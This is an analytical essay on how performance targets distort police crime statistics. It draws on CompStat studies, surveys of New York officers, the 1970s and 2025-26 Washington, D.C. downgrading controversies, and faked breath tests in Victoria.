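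When the funder does reward the metric, the agency pursues it in addition to its old goal. Manheim and Garrabrant call the results cobra effects, after a story about colonial India. British officials supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more snakes than before. A police equivalent would be a squad that is paid per drug arrest and has its informants talk people into selling drugs. The squad's arrest count would be accurate, so an auditor who checked only the records would find nothing wrong.

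In a milder version, the agency only chooses among the cases it already has. *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (Eckhouse, 2020) recounts an old finding that employment counsellors turned to clients who were easier to place when supervisors monitored how many clients they placed in jobs. Detectives can similarly raise their clearance rate by working only on burglaries with a named suspect.

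### Four ways to falsify a police figure

The examples in this table come from Eckhouse and from *Police Manipulations of Crime Reporting* (Eterno, Verma and Silverman, 2014), a survey of retired New York officers.

| Method | Example | Risk to the person who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Not recording | A supervisor tells officers to take no robbery report unless the victim comes to the station | Leaves little paperwork, but the victim knows, and there may be a record of the emergency call |
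| Downgrading | An officer writes up a burglary as criminal trespass, or undervalues stolen goods | Leaves a report that an auditor can compare with the victim's account |
| Unfounding | A detective closes a genuine rape report as false | Adds to a total that the department sends to the FBI |
| Inventing activity | A detective arrests someone without enough evidence to clear a case | The person arrested may fight the case or sue |

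One retired officer described a clear robbery that was recorded as two misdemeanours (a larceny and an assault). This removes a major crime from the figures but raises the total number of offences by one, so an analyst who checked only the total would miss the downgrading.

These risks are usually small and distant. Eckhouse points out that any backlash tends to come long after the CompStat meeting, and only if journalists or the government mount a large investigation. Victims can suffer much more. In 2002, New York police recorded a string of sexual assaults in one neighbourhood as criminal trespass and other misdemeanours. The attacker grew bolder over two months, and detectives discovered the pattern only after his arrest and confession.

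### Why well-meaning officers might do it

Eckhouse's model explains how monitoring can push even conscientious officers towards work that yields easy numbers. An officer chooses between shirking, long-term work such as a complex investigation, and guaranteed work such as arresting people for minor drug offences. The supervisor prefers long-term work but cannot tell a stalled investigation from shirking, since neither has produced any results yet.

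Let $m$ be the chance that the supervisor checks, $z$ the penalty for having nothing to show, and $p$ the chance that a long-term project succeeds. If $y_s$, $y_l$ and $y_g$ are what the officer gets from each choice without monitoring, the payoffs are

$$\text{shirking: } y_s - mz \qquad \text{long-term: } y_l - (1-p)mz \qquad \text{guaranteed: } y_g$$

Suppose the officer values shirking at 9, long-term work at 8 and guaranteed work at 6. Suppose also that the penalty is 10 and that half of long-term projects succeed.

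| Chance of a check | Shirking | Long-term work | Guaranteed work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **9** | 8 | 6 |
| 30% | 6 | **6.5** | 6 |
| 50% | 4 | 5.5 | **6** |

Without monitoring, the officer shirks. Moderate monitoring makes investigating the best choice, but heavier monitoring makes drug arrests more attractive, even though the officer would prefer investigating to making drug arrests if nobody were checking. If only one investigation in five succeeded and the officer valued investigating just as much, no level of monitoring would make it the best choice. The officer therefore gives up the hardest investigations first.

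Eckhouse counts falsifying data as guaranteed work because it reliably improves the figures. The basic model therefore treats a drug arrest and a false report alike, though many officers who would make the arrest would refuse to file the false report. The model is better at explaining why officers are tempted to falsify data than at predicting which of them will do it.

### When the report is a signal

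*Juking the Stats* (Gibilisco and Horz, 2026, accepted at the *Review of Economic Studies*) analyses a game in which an offender decides whether to commit a crime, and an enforcer, such as a police force, chooses how much effort to make and how to report the outcome. The enforcer may misreport because it cares about what others infer from its report.

Gibilisco and Horz show that the game can have several equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Two departments with the same level of crime and the same rules could therefore differ in how honestly they report.

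A simpler, invented example shows one way this can happen. Half of a city's commanders are capable and half are weak. Capable commanders have a bad month 30 per cent of the time and weak ones 70 per cent. If everyone reports honestly, the mayor will put the chance that a commander is capable at 70 per cent after a good month and 30 per cent after a bad one, so a commander who hides a bad month gains 40 points. If everyone hides bad months, a good report leaves the chance at 50 per cent. But a mayor who then sees a single bad report may conclude that the commander who filed it is certainly weak, and that commander loses all 50 points. If commanders would hide a bad month only for a gain of more than 45 points, both universal honesty and universal hiding are stable.

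Gibilisco and Horz also work out when the enforcer reports too little crime and when it reports too much. A department that wants low figures has reason to under-report, but a drugs squad may over-report to look busy, or a chief may do so to justify hiring more officers.

Their most surprising result is that making figures harder to manipulate can increase manipulation. One possible reason is that people trust figures more when faking them is hard, which makes a fake more valuable. Suppose a mayor receives 300 monthly precinct reports, each saying "good" or "bad". A good report is worth up to 10 points to the commander, in proportion to the mayor's confidence that it is true, and a bad report is worth nothing. A commander can cut the chance of a bad month from 70 to 50 per cent by putting in 1.1 points of extra effort.

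| | Faking costs 5 points | Faking costs 6 points |
|---|---|---|
| Truly bad months | 210 | 150 |
| Bad months reported as good | 90 | 100 |
| Months reported as bad | 120 | 50 |

When faking a report loses a commander 5 points, the mayor receives 180 good reports, of which 90 are true and 90 are faked. Each good report is worth 5 points, so commanders gain nothing by faking more. A truly good month is worth 5 points more than a bad one, so extra effort brings an expected gain of only 1 point and isn't worth making. When faking loses a commander 6 points, the expected gain from effort rises to 1.2 points, so commanders make the effort and have fewer bad months. The mayor then has more reason to trust a good report, so commanders can fake 100 reports, up from 90, before the value of each good report falls to 6 points.

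The 60 fewer bad months still justify the higher cost in this example. But an evaluator who used the official reports would find a 58 per cent fall in bad months when the true fall was 29 per cent. In Gibilisco and Horz's game, a policy's effect on reported crime also differs from its effect on true crime, and the error can be in either direction.

Misreporting matters for any study that uses police records to judge a policy. Levitt explained in 1998 that random errors in recorded crime make estimates of a policy's effect less precise but do not bias them. Errors related to the policy do bias them, and CompStat could easily cause such errors. *Getting the Crime Rate Down* describes Nixon's 1968 proposal to test his anti-crime measures using Washington's crime statistics. The same problem threatened that test.

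Penalties sometimes work as intended. In *How policing incentives affect crime, measurement, and justice*, Adamson and Rentschler (2025) ran an experiment in which some participants acted as police officers and others as civilians who could produce or steal. Reprimanding officers more severely for punishing innocent people reduced wrongful punishments and raised civilians' incomes, without changing the amount of crime. In the model from an earlier version, *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime* (2021), strengthening police incentives at first reduces crime, but beyond some point it increases both crime and the clearance rate, so a funder who looked only at clearances would think the stronger incentives were working.

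### Rape reports before and after CompStat

Researchers usually cannot detect manipulation in national statistics, because a department that downgrades a robbery sends the FBI only the lesser offence. Unfounding is visible in the data, however, because the FBI collects the number of reports that departments close as unfounded. Eckhouse argues that police can misuse this category more easily for rape than for other violent crimes, because many people wrongly believe that rape reports are especially likely to be false.

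Eckhouse used newspapers, police websites and other public sources to find out when large American cities had adopted CompStat or a similar system. The study compared 47 departments before and after adoption, from 1990 to 2013, controlling for fixed differences between cities and for national trends. On average, departments closed 6.8 per cent of rape reports as unfounded. Adopting CompStat was associated with a rise in that share of nearly 2 percentage points, or 1.6 points after controlling for changes in population.

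To check whether CompStat had simply made departments keep better records, which should have raised unfounding for other crimes too, Eckhouse ran the same test on murders, which are hard to hide, and car thefts, which some owners invent to claim insurance. Neither showed a statistically significant change. Eckhouse describes these estimates as an order of magnitude smaller than those for rape, but the ones for car theft are about a fifth to a quarter as large, which makes the check weaker than Eckhouse suggests. Subtracting the car theft estimates would still leave a rise of 1.3 to 1.5 points for rape.

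The murder and car theft results also can't rule out a change that affected only rape cases, such as a new specialist unit introduced with CompStat. Cities did not adopt CompStat at random, and econometricians have since shown that this kind of before-and-after regression can mislead when cities adopt a policy in different years and its effects grow over time. On balance, the result is still fairly good evidence that CompStat led some departments to dismiss genuine rape reports.

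The finding is much weaker evidence of how far manipulation distorted crime figures overall. In a city with 400 rape reports a year, a rise of 2 percentage points means about eight more reports closed as unfounded. Eckhouse calls the finding a lower bound, probably far below the true level of manipulation, because it misses downgrading and unrecorded crimes. But the size of the effect for rape can't be used to estimate the effect for burglary.

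Another of Eckhouse's results gives some reason to doubt that downgrading was widespread. If departments that adopted CompStat had begun to hide many serious crimes, their recorded serious crime should have dropped, unless true crime or reporting had risen. Eckhouse found no drop. But the estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error of more than 6,000 crimes per city each year, so it could easily miss a substantial amount of downgrading.

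There is stronger evidence that police favour work that is sure to produce countable results. Outside New York, adopting CompStat was associated with at least 3,500 more arrests for minor offences per city each year, about 12 per cent of the median. Clearance rates for serious crimes also improved, but more than half of the improvement for rape came from police classifying more reports as false or baseless.

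### What retired New York officers reported

John Eterno, a criminologist and retired New York police captain, and his colleague Eli Silverman have surveyed retired officers. Mother Jones' *Just Like in "The Wire," Real FBI Crime Stats Are "Juked"* (2012) describes their first survey, of 400 retired commanders. Their second survey, with Arvind Verma, covered all ranks and allows a comparison between periods.

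In March 2012 Eterno and colleagues emailed 4,069 retired officers and received 1,962 replies, a response rate of 48.2 per cent. They analysed 1,770 of these, excluding people who had retired before 1981 or had not given a usable retirement date. Respondents rated pressure from management on a scale of 1 to 10.

| | Retired 1981–1993 | Retired 1994–2001 | Retired 2002–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of reports changed to improve the figures | 30.3% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
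| Pressure to reduce major crime figures | 4.46 | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Pressure to downgrade major crimes | 3.77 | 4.16 | 5.63 |
| Pressure to report accurately | 5.25 | 5.75 | 5.28 |

The department seems to have asked for both lower crime figures and accurate ones when it introduced CompStat, but the pressure for accuracy later faded. Manipulation predated CompStat, since nearly a third of the officers who retired before its introduction also knew of the practice.

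The wording makes the percentages hard to interpret. Eterno and colleagues asked officers whether they had "personal knowledge" of changed reports, and acknowledge that this knowledge could have come from someone else. They think it very unlikely that several respondents were describing the same event, but a notorious case in one precinct could have produced many positive answers. They also did not ask what share of reports officers had changed, so the 371 people who knew of five or more cases could have worked in precincts that recorded thousands of crimes honestly. Hospital and insurance records are a better test of how much of New York's fall in crime was real.

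The instructions also make the groups hard to compare. People who retired before 1994 answered about their whole careers, while everyone else answered only about the years from 1994 onwards. Someone who retired in 1998 was describing about four years, and someone who retired in 2007 about thirteen. Even if officers had learned of manipulation at a steady rate, the last group would have reported more of it, so the jump from 34.5 to 55.5 per cent is weak evidence that manipulation increased after 2001. The ratings of pressure are better evidence, because they don't build up over time in the same way.

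Officers who retired between 1994 and 2001 knew of slightly more manipulation from a few years under CompStat than earlier retirees did from their entire careers, which strengthens the case that manipulation got worse when CompStat began. Fading memories may explain some of the difference, since the earlier group had been retired for at least 18 years.

The direction of the selection bias is unclear. The addresses came from a police department list that retirees join voluntarily, partly so that the department can call on them in an emergency. Eterno and colleagues think this made their sample friendlier to the department. But more than half the people they contacted did not reply, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The invitation probably limited this effect, because it described a study of the department's management and did not mention crime figures.

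Eterno and colleagues also found that each extra point of reported pressure to downgrade was associated with 36 per cent higher odds of knowing about changed reports, while rank, race and gender made no significant difference. The association is weaker evidence than it seems, because the two questions are closely related and an officer who resented the department might have answered both harshly.

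### Fraud, pressure and honest mistakes

An officer who records a burglary as trespass may be committing fraud, responding to unspoken pressure, or making an honest mistake. A funder needs to know which, because the remedy for fraud is discipline, the remedy for pressure is a change in incentives, and the remedy for mistakes is training.

Proving fraud requires evidence of what someone knew or intended. Adrian Schoolcraft, a New York officer, secretly recorded supervisors breaking department rules by telling whole shifts not to take robbery reports from victims unwilling to return to the station. An internal investigation later confirmed his allegations. A report is also much more suspicious if someone rewrote its facts after an interview than if its facts are accurate but its category is wrong.

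Pressure can produce the same false figures without an order, even if a commander only asks, week after week, why robberies are rising. Sparrow warns that pressure becomes destructive once a department has made all the reductions it can make honestly, and compares it to a power screwdriver that keeps turning after the screw is in. Eterno and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in New York, where reported crime had already fallen by more than 60 per cent by 2001. One officer who retired in 2002 wrote that "otherwise ethical men were driven to cook the books".

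Honest mistakes should usually go in both directions. Suppose an auditor rereads 400 reports and finds 38 in the wrong category. If 20 are too low and 18 too high, carelessness is a good explanation. If 35 are too low and only three too high, chance is a poor explanation, because random errors would lean that far downward only about once in 30 million audits. But this would not prove that anyone was under pressure, since a confusing form could also push mistakes in one direction.

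An auditor can help distinguish pressure from a badly designed form by checking whether the errors occur where officers have an incentive to make them. If New York officers undervalue stolen goods mainly when the true value would make the theft a major crime, pressure is the more likely cause. The auditor can also check whether the errors began when the figure became a target, and whether similar errors appear in a new precinct after a commander moves there. Errors caused by pressure should appear in many officers' reports, while those caused by one dishonest supervisor should be concentrated in the reports that supervisor handled.

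Auditors need to reread reports or contact victims because false reporting and real improvement can look the same in the totals. *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification* (2025) studies the general problem, in which people can respond to a decision rule by changing what they do or by lying about it. It notes that an earlier method could rank people by how likely they were to misreport but did not distinguish lying from real change.

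Even rereading reports may not show what supervisors intended. In 2013, a committee appointed by the New York Police Department found that serious errors had persisted in certain precincts after supervisors reviewed the reports. It left open whether those supervisors had been careless or complicit.

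## Disputed crime figures in Washington, D.C., in the 1970s and 2025–26

Police in Washington, D.C., have twice faced well-documented accusations of downgrading crimes to make the city look safer, first under President Nixon and again in 2025–26 under President Trump. The city's figures mattered to both presidents because the federal government has far more power over Washington than over other American cities. Both times, investigators found misclassified crime reports but had more trouble establishing who was responsible and whether crime had really fallen.

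### Nixon's promise and the $50 theft

Nixon campaigned in 1968 on reducing crime, although crime was mainly a matter for state and local governments. Washington was the exception, and he proposed making it a "national laboratory" for his policies. *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, a 1974 article by David Seidman and Michael Couzens, reports that the city's police force grew from 2,958 officers in mid-1968 to 5,100 by September 1970. The city also installed brighter street lights, and a new drug treatment programme grew from 10 patients to more than 2,300 within a year.

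The usual measure of success was the FBI's Crime Index, the total of seven kinds of crime. One of them was larceny, meaning theft without force or fraud, which counted only if the property was worth at least $50. An officer could keep a bicycle theft out of the Index by valuing the bicycle at $49. That value was hard to disprove because the bicycle was gone and its owner might be exaggerating its worth for the insurance.

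After rising by 26 per cent in 1969, the Index fell by about 5 per cent in 1970.

| Washington, D.C. | 1969 | 1970 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 287 | 221 | −23% |
| Robbery | 12,366 | 11,816 | −4% |
| Aggravated assault | 3,609 | 4,089 | +13% |
| Burglary | 22,933 | 22,348 | −3% |
| Larceny of $50 or more | 11,508 | 9,414 | −18% |
| Car theft | 11,190 | 11,110 | −1% |
| All Index crimes, including rape | 62,229 | 59,311 | −5% |

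Larceny accounted for 72 per cent of the net fall. Without it, the Index would have fallen by only 1.6 per cent.

In August 1971 Patrick Collins, a reporter at the *Washington Daily News*, found several thefts that police had valued at about $49. In some of them, insurers had paid the victim several hundred dollars more than that. The police chief, Jerry Wilson, replied that stolen property was hard to value and that officers had always made mistakes. This was a fair answer to a handful of cases, since an honest department would also get some values wrong.

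### Looking for a change in August 1969

The important question for Seidman and Couzens was whether undervaluing had become more common. Wilson had become chief in August 1969 and had reportedly threatened to replace commanders who could not reduce crime. If officers responded by undervaluing property, the share of thefts recorded as above $50 should have dropped. Inflation would otherwise push the share up, because something worth $48 a few years earlier might now be worth more than $50. The share was generally rising in other large cities, and it rose in Washington until 1969, then fell sharply in 1970.

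The monthly figures showed the break more clearly. Large and small thefts had gone up and down together since at least January 1962, but for a year or more after Wilson took over they moved in nearly opposite directions. Seidman and Couzens fitted a straight line to the months before and after the change, having adjusted for the seasons:

$$\text{small thefts} = A + B \times \text{large thefts}$$

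Before the change, $B$ was 1.24, and large thefts explained 81 per cent of the variation in small ones. Afterwards, $B$ was 0.31, which was not statistically significant, and large thefts explained less than 9 per cent. A Chow test, which checks whether two periods need different regression lines, gave a value of 86, when about 5 would have been significant at the 1 per cent level. Seidman and Couzens admitted that the errors in neighbouring months were related, which makes the test result look more certain than it is, but the break is also obvious in their graphs.

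Nixon's programme might have deterred large thefts but not small ones. Seidman and Couzens thought this unlikely, partly because often nobody knows how much stolen property is worth until the police value it. That argument is weak, since thieves can usually tell expensive items from cheap ones.

The police had a better explanation, a change in record-keeping, but it accounts for little of the break unless the change also affected many thefts worth between $5 and $50. Station houses used to write petty thefts, especially those of $5 or less, in complaint books alongside dog bites, and these thefts never reached the central records. Wilson ordered an end to the books in November 1969, which would have raised the number of small thefts on record without any downgrading. When Seidman and Couzens removed thefts under $5, the remaining series had a correlation of 0.989 with the original, and the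 break was still there, though it may have come slightly later.

After August 1969, the burglary count kept moving roughly in line with the count of large thefts. Seidman and Couzens concluded from this that police had also downgraded burglaries, though to a lesser extent. This inference is less convincing because a real fall in serious property crime would have had the same effect. Seidman and Couzens reached no conclusion about robbery.

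Seidman and Couzens then looked at monthly figures for 29 other cities. Most had no such break, so a national change in theft or prices is unlikely to explain Washington's. A similar pattern appeared in Baltimore, Atlanta, Chicago, Cleveland, Oakland and Seattle. In Baltimore, patrolmen had told a newspaper that they had orders to downgrade reports. The evidence for the other five cities is weak, because Seidman and Couzens knew little about how police there kept records and were looking for a pattern that could have begun in any month over nine years.

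In Philadelphia, by contrast, recorded major crimes rose from 16,773 in 1951 to 28,560 in 1953, after a new police commissioner, having discovered that the department had been faking its records, set up a central reporting system.

### The audit and Wilson's defence

After meeting with Nixon in October 1971, Wilson announced an outside audit. The consulting firm Ernst & Ernst sampled thefts that police had valued at between $35 and $65 and estimated the property's actual value.

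| Year to June | Thefts sampled | Police valued under $50 | Wrongly put under $50 | Under $50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 149 | 41% | 18 | 32% |
| 1971 | 142 | 54% | 11 | 48% |
| 1972 | 149 | 64% | 35 | 43% |

Of the 73 errors that put a theft in the wrong category, 64 made the theft look less serious, an imbalance too large for carelessness alone to explain. Owners who exaggerated their losses could account for some of it, particularly in 1972, when the police had begun to record the owner's valuation as well as the officer's.

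The audit period began in July 1969, a month before Wilson took over, so it could not show whether undervaluing had increased under him. Seidman and Couzens point out that the steady rise in the share of thefts under $50 disappears after correction. But the rise between 1970 and 1971 remains, and the auditors found fewer errors in 1971 than the year before. The audit is good evidence that officers undervalued thefts while Wilson was chief, but much weaker evidence that the practice grew.

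In September 1972 the *Washington Post* reported that police filed no written report on almost 40 per cent of calls about major crimes. Ernst & Ernst thought such errors were very rare. Wilson called a news conference to deny that anyone had manipulated the figures. He also said he had never doubted that "if crime was not reduced I would probably be replaced". Campbell had this kind of pressure in mind, and Wilson was reportedly threatening to replace his own commanders if crime did not fall. But there is no good evidence that Wilson ordered any downgrading. The *Post* had interviewed officers the year before, heard conflicting accounts of direct and indirect pressure, and concluded that headquarters had issued no official orders to manipulate the figures.

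Some of the fall in crime was probably real, because it included crimes that are hard to keep out of the records. Murders fell by 23 per cent in 1970, and car thefts fell by 21 per cent between the first half of 1970 and the first half of 1971. Seidman and Couzens claimed only that downgrading explained at least part of the decline, and their evidence supports that. But they went too far in calling the FBI's system "useless as a tool for evaluation of social policy", since some of its categories were much harder to distort than others.

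The FBI dropped the $50 threshold in January 1973 and began counting every larceny in the Index. This removed the incentive for police to record stolen property as worth $49, but it also ruled out the comparison that had exposed the practice.

### Two readings of the same eight interviews

Washington's Metropolitan Police Department began adopting parts of CompStat in 2002 and now publishes a daily crime report covering nine categories of offence. Its *MPD Statement on Public Safety in the District of Columbia* (2025) reported that violent crime had fallen by 35 per cent in 2024, with homicides down 32 per cent and robberies down 39 per cent. In May 2025, President Trump said that crime in the city was down by 25 per cent. In August he said that crime was getting worse, accused police officials of manipulating the figures, and took temporary control of the department.

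The House oversight committee then interviewed the seven serving district commanders and one on suspension. Its Republican majority published its account, *Leadership Breakdown* (2025), in December, six days after the police chief, Pamela Smith, announced her resignation. Unnamed commanders said that Smith held two crime briefings a week in person and three by video, and humiliated people whose figures had gone up. One, whose district had about 13 robberies in a day, said of the briefing that followed, "I did feel like I did the robberies". Smith also wanted to be told, before officers classified it, about any crime that would enter the daily report.

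The Republicans say that superiors told commanders many times to downgrade crimes, but they describe only one instruction in detail. Someone had fired a gun without hitting anyone, and the commander reported an assault with a dangerous weapon. A superior passed on an executive assistant chief's view that the offence was endangerment with a firearm, a newer category that the daily report leaves out. The commander thought the department was misusing that category. Another commander took over a district and found burglaries recorded as unlawful entry and theft, even though the reports described residents coming home to an open door and a missing television.

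Five days later, House Oversight Committee Democrats published *Exposing the False Claims Justifying the Trump Administration's Attacks* (2025), which used the same interviews to argue that the commanders had refuted the accusations. All eight said crime had fallen since 2023, and several called the daily report accurate. The commander who found the disguised burglaries also said that hiding crimes would be self-defeating, because the chief would send officers elsewhere. Another thought that most cases of gun endangerment would previously have counted as unlawful discharge, a lesser offence, so the new category had made these cases count as more serious.

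Both parties overstate their case. The Democrats say commanders consistently denied feeling pressure to downgrade, but one told the committee there was "always pressure" to use the offences that the public doesn't see. The Republicans treat pressure to lower crime as if it were an order to falsify reports. One commander, who had felt no pressure to change classifications, thought that anyone whose numbers rose might lose their post. That is a reason to downgrade crimes even without an order, which may be how the two accounts fit together. Since both parties chose which passages to quote, and the Republicans had not released the full transcripts when the Democrats replied, it is hard to say which view was more common among the eight.

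### Prosecutors and internal investigators

In December 2025, Jeanine Pirro, the chief federal prosecutor in Washington, announced the results of a separate investigation, in which her office reviewed almost 6,000 reports and interviewed more than 50 witnesses. According to the Washington Examiner's *Pirro says MPD statistics were manipulated but decides against pursuing charges*, she said that police had misclassified "a significant number" of reports, making crime look lower than it was, but that the conduct did not justify criminal charges.

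That phrase could cover a few hundred reports or a few thousand. How her staff chose the reports also matters, because categories that are easy to abuse should contain more errors than police reports in general. House Oversight Committee Democrats cite a leaked draft from her office. They say it identified only six wrong uses of gun endangerment, none of which should have been classified as assault with a dangerous weapon, and ten aggravated assaults that should have been. If so, the Republicans' main example was rare. But the Democrats had a strong incentive to pick the smallest numbers in the draft, and those numbers don't cover theft or burglary.

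Pirro accepted that crime had fallen. In FOX 5 DC's *Pirro says Trump reduced DC crime 'more than originally thought'*, she argued that the hidden crimes made Trump's achievement greater, because crime had started from a higher level. If police left out 10 per cent of crimes both before and after federal officers arrived, a recorded fall from 900 to 720 would be a true fall from 1,000 to 800. The true fall would be larger by 20 crimes, but both falls would be 20 per cent. The true percentage fall would be larger than the recorded one only if police had hidden a greater share of crimes before the takeover than after it.

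The department's own investigators finished a 554-page report in the spring of 2026. The department has not published it, but NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting* describes a copy. The investigators accuse several officials of pressing officers to record violent assaults, robberies and thefts as lesser offences, and others of improperly editing reports, sometimes at a superior's direction.

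The Washington Times (2026) reports that one captain admitted mislabelling crimes as less severe and blamed "extreme pressure and maltreatment from command staff". Investigators found that the captain had downgraded 360 thefts to "taking property without right", a lesser offence that the daily report omits. They also found that a former district commander had reclassified 157 offences, though the commander said the changes had made the records more accurate. Straight Arrow News' *Top DC police brass on leave after crime stat controversy* reports an allegation that another commander directed captains to reclassify 390 thefts.

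"Taking property without right" works much like the $49 valuation. Every thief takes property without a right to it, so an officer can use the category without inventing any facts. Police in one district were using it years before Smith became chief. WUSA9 obtained an email in which a captain told officers to use it for thefts of property worth less than $25. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet, dates the email to March 2019 and traces the idea to April 2018, when a senior officer asked for "a solution for the theft problem". It also cites court records in which a former lieutenant acknowledged that police used the category because the daily report did not track it. If the court records are as described, they are better evidence of intent than most of the testimony from 2025, and they make it hard to blame the whole practice on Smith.

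Smith has repeatedly denied manipulating the figures and said that the inquiries were not the reason she resigned. The internal investigators concluded that her treatment of senior staff had a "drastic and negative effect" on the department but did not find that she had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime.

The department placed 13 officials on leave in May 2026 and proposed to fire them, though Straight Arrow News reports 14 termination notices. Eleven were still on leave in late July, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Washington crime stats system experienced a systemic breakdown of internal controls* (2026). NOTUS expected the disciplinary proceedings to take a long time, so the accusations against most of them were still unproven.

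### The inspector general's inspection

Mayor Muriel Bowser also asked the city's inspector general to look into the allegations, hoping for a less partisan view. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General published *The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls* in July 2026. To avoid repeating the other investigations, the inspectors examined whether the department had a system that would catch errors. They read its policies and a sample of reports, interviewed 30 officers and staff, and rode along with patrols. They did not test whether past crime figures were accurate.

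Until about 2013, a Staff Review Unit outside the patrol chain of command checked whether each report's offence category matched the facts it described. The unit could send reports back for correction, and its coordinator had the final say in disputes. When the department changed its computer system, it closed the unit and never replaced it. That left district commanders and their supervisors to catch the errors, although their superiors judged them by the resulting crime figures.

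The current records system also lets authorised users change the offence category in an approved report without a second approval. It does not notify the officer who wrote the report or that officer's supervisor. Staff need this access to correct details for the FBI. The software logs every edit, but no unit routinely read the logs, so a dishonest supervisor could downgrade a robbery with little risk that anyone would notice.

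The inspectors also examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025, and found that 66 of them, or 62 per cent, had a blank or inadequate narrative or lacked other required information. Because the sample contained only rejected reports, this figure measures how often missing content was the reason for rejection, not the error rate for the whole department or the number of bad reports that supervisors missed. The software was flawed because it let officers submit incomplete reports. In 13 cases the supervisor had given no reason for the rejection, which would have made it harder for the officer to correct the mistake.

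In August 2025 a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single number, apparently believing that they concerned one event. The calls were about three separate burglaries, and the mistake was avoided because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. Staff told the inspectors that such cases were uncommon.

Some interviewees said that supervisors had influenced classifications "to align with anticipated or desired crime trends". The inspectors did not check these accounts against individual cases. The review unit had closed a decade before recorded crime began to fall from its 2023 peak. Its absence helps explain how downgrading could go unnoticed, but can't by itself explain why the figures fell when they did.

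The department accepted all but one of the inspectors' five recommendations, the exception being a proposal to compare emergency calls with the resulting reports. It argued that differences are to be expected because call operators are not trained in criminal law. That is true of how crimes are categorized, but the comparison could also reveal calls that never led to a report, the problem the *Washington Post* raised in 1972.

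### Why the city and the FBI publish different numbers

For 2025, the city reported 126 homicides and the FBI reported 116. According to the D.C. Office of the Inspector General, each figure is correct under the rules used to produce it.

| | City's public figures | FBI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | D.C. law | FBI's own |
| Categories | Nine | Dozens |
| Unit | Incidents | Victims |
| Several offences in one incident | Most serious only | Up to ten |
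| Agencies | Metropolitan Police only | Also others, such as the transit police |
| Date | When someone reported it | When it happened |

Suppose a man uses pepper spray on three people outside a bar. D.C. law may treat this as simple assault, which is not one of the nine public categories, so the city's figures would not include it. The FBI treats an assault with pepper spray as aggravated and counts each victim separately, so its figures would include three aggravated assaults.

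The homicide gap must have a different cause, because counting victims and including other agencies would both tend to raise the FBI's number. A more likely explanation is that the city and the FBI date homicides differently. If someone dies in 2025 of a wound from 2022, the city can count the death in the year police classify it as a homicide, while the FBI would date it to the year of the attack.

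These rules can also make the two sources disagree about how fast crime is falling. Suppose that in one year the city has 1,000 assaults in its public categories and 1,000 that only the FBI counts as violent, and that the next year the counts are 650 and 1,150. The city would announce a fall of 35 per cent, while the FBI's figures would show a fall of 10 per cent. The same totals could result from a real drop in serious attacks alongside a rise in others, or from officers moving some attacks into the categories that the public doesn't see.

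The FBI's figures are still a useful check on this kind of downgrading. If an officer records a stabbing under a lesser D.C. offence but describes it honestly, staff can give it the right FBI category. After 2013 the department's few remaining reviewers worked mainly on complying with the federal rules. But the check fails if the officer leaves the knife out of the report, because both sets of figures depend on what officers write.

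### Misclassification, orders and the fall in crime

Washington police classified some crimes as less serious than they were, as one captain has admitted. Nobody has established how many crimes were misclassified. The 360 thefts in that captain's case matter for the theft count, but they can't explain a fall in homicides or robberies.

There is also good evidence that some officers received instructions from their superiors. The 2019 email is a written instruction from a captain, who ranks far below the chief. The claim that the department's top leadership gave such instructions rests mainly on one commander's account of a single phone call, about a shooting whose classification may have been open to honest disagreement. No investigation has shown that Smith gave such an order. There is much stronger evidence that her briefings frightened commanders, and that fear may have been enough to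 affect classifications without an order.

Crime almost certainly fell after 2023. Homicides have fallen every year since, and all eight commanders said crime was down, including those most critical of Smith. For the 35 per cent fall in violent crime in 2024 to be entirely false, police would have had to hide more than a third of the violent crimes they would have counted the year before. If they had hidden an extra 10 per cent, the true fall would have been about 28 per cent.

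## Payments that depended on reported results

The Washington officers who relabelled thefts may have been protecting their careers, but their department was not paid for each theft they removed from the daily report. Governments in Australia, England and the United States have tied money to results that the recipients reported themselves. Four of these schemes had well-documented failures, two of which did not require anyone to falsify a record.

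### Roadside breath tests in Victoria

Police in the Australian state of Victoria stop drivers and ask them to blow into a hand-held breath tester. The state's road-accident insurer, the Transport Accident Commission, usually gave the police A$4 million a year, according to OHS Career. The state's budget papers also set targets for breath testing. In April 2017 the force decided to raise the number of tests from 3.2 million a year to 4.5 million, only because of the number of licensed drivers in Victoria.

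Five months later, an anonymous complainant told the insurer that officers were faking tests and that the force was using the numbers to obtain money fraudulently. Police investigators searched 17.7 million test records for runs of ten or more tests no more than 30 seconds apart, and found 258,509 such tests, 1.5 per cent of the total. The New Daily's *Police faked roadside breath tests to meet ‘meaningless’ targets, probe finds* (2019) describes how officers had blown into the straw themselves or put a finger over the hole. The insurer suspended its A$4 million, and the police set up an inquiry under Neil Comrie, a former chief commissioner.

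The 258,000 breath tests that news reports called faked were those that fitted a suspicious pattern. In *Investigation into the falsification of Preliminary Breath Tests within Victoria Police* (2018), Taskforce Deliver reported that field trials showed the pattern was not proof of faking, because an officer walking along a queue of stopped cars might well test drivers fast enough to produce it. The police had first called the figure, 1.5 per cent of tests, a minimum, but the taskforce thought the true number was unknowable and probably lower, perhaps much lower. It still found that faking was widespread and long-standing, and that experienced officers taught it to recruits.

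Even if all the suspect tests were fake, they inflated the total by only about 1.5 per cent. The way officers carried out genuine tests probably did more harm. The budget papers set a target of 99.5 per cent of tests showing a driver within the legal limit, presumably as a sign that few people were driving drunk. But the police choose where to test. At 3.2 million tests a year, the force could catch at most 16,000 drivers over the limit and still meet the target. If it had moved its checkpoints closer to late-closing bars and caught 20,000, it would have missed the target with a compliance rate of 99.4 per cent. The taskforce found that officers ran operations to produce as many tests as possible while avoiding drivers who were likely to fail. Many officers said they had instructions to avoid detecting impaired drivers.

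Both practices are examples of adversarial Goodhart, but only the faking involved false records. Avoiding drunk drivers is also partly causal Goodhart, because choosing certain roads raised the share of drivers who passed the test without changing how many people drove drunk.

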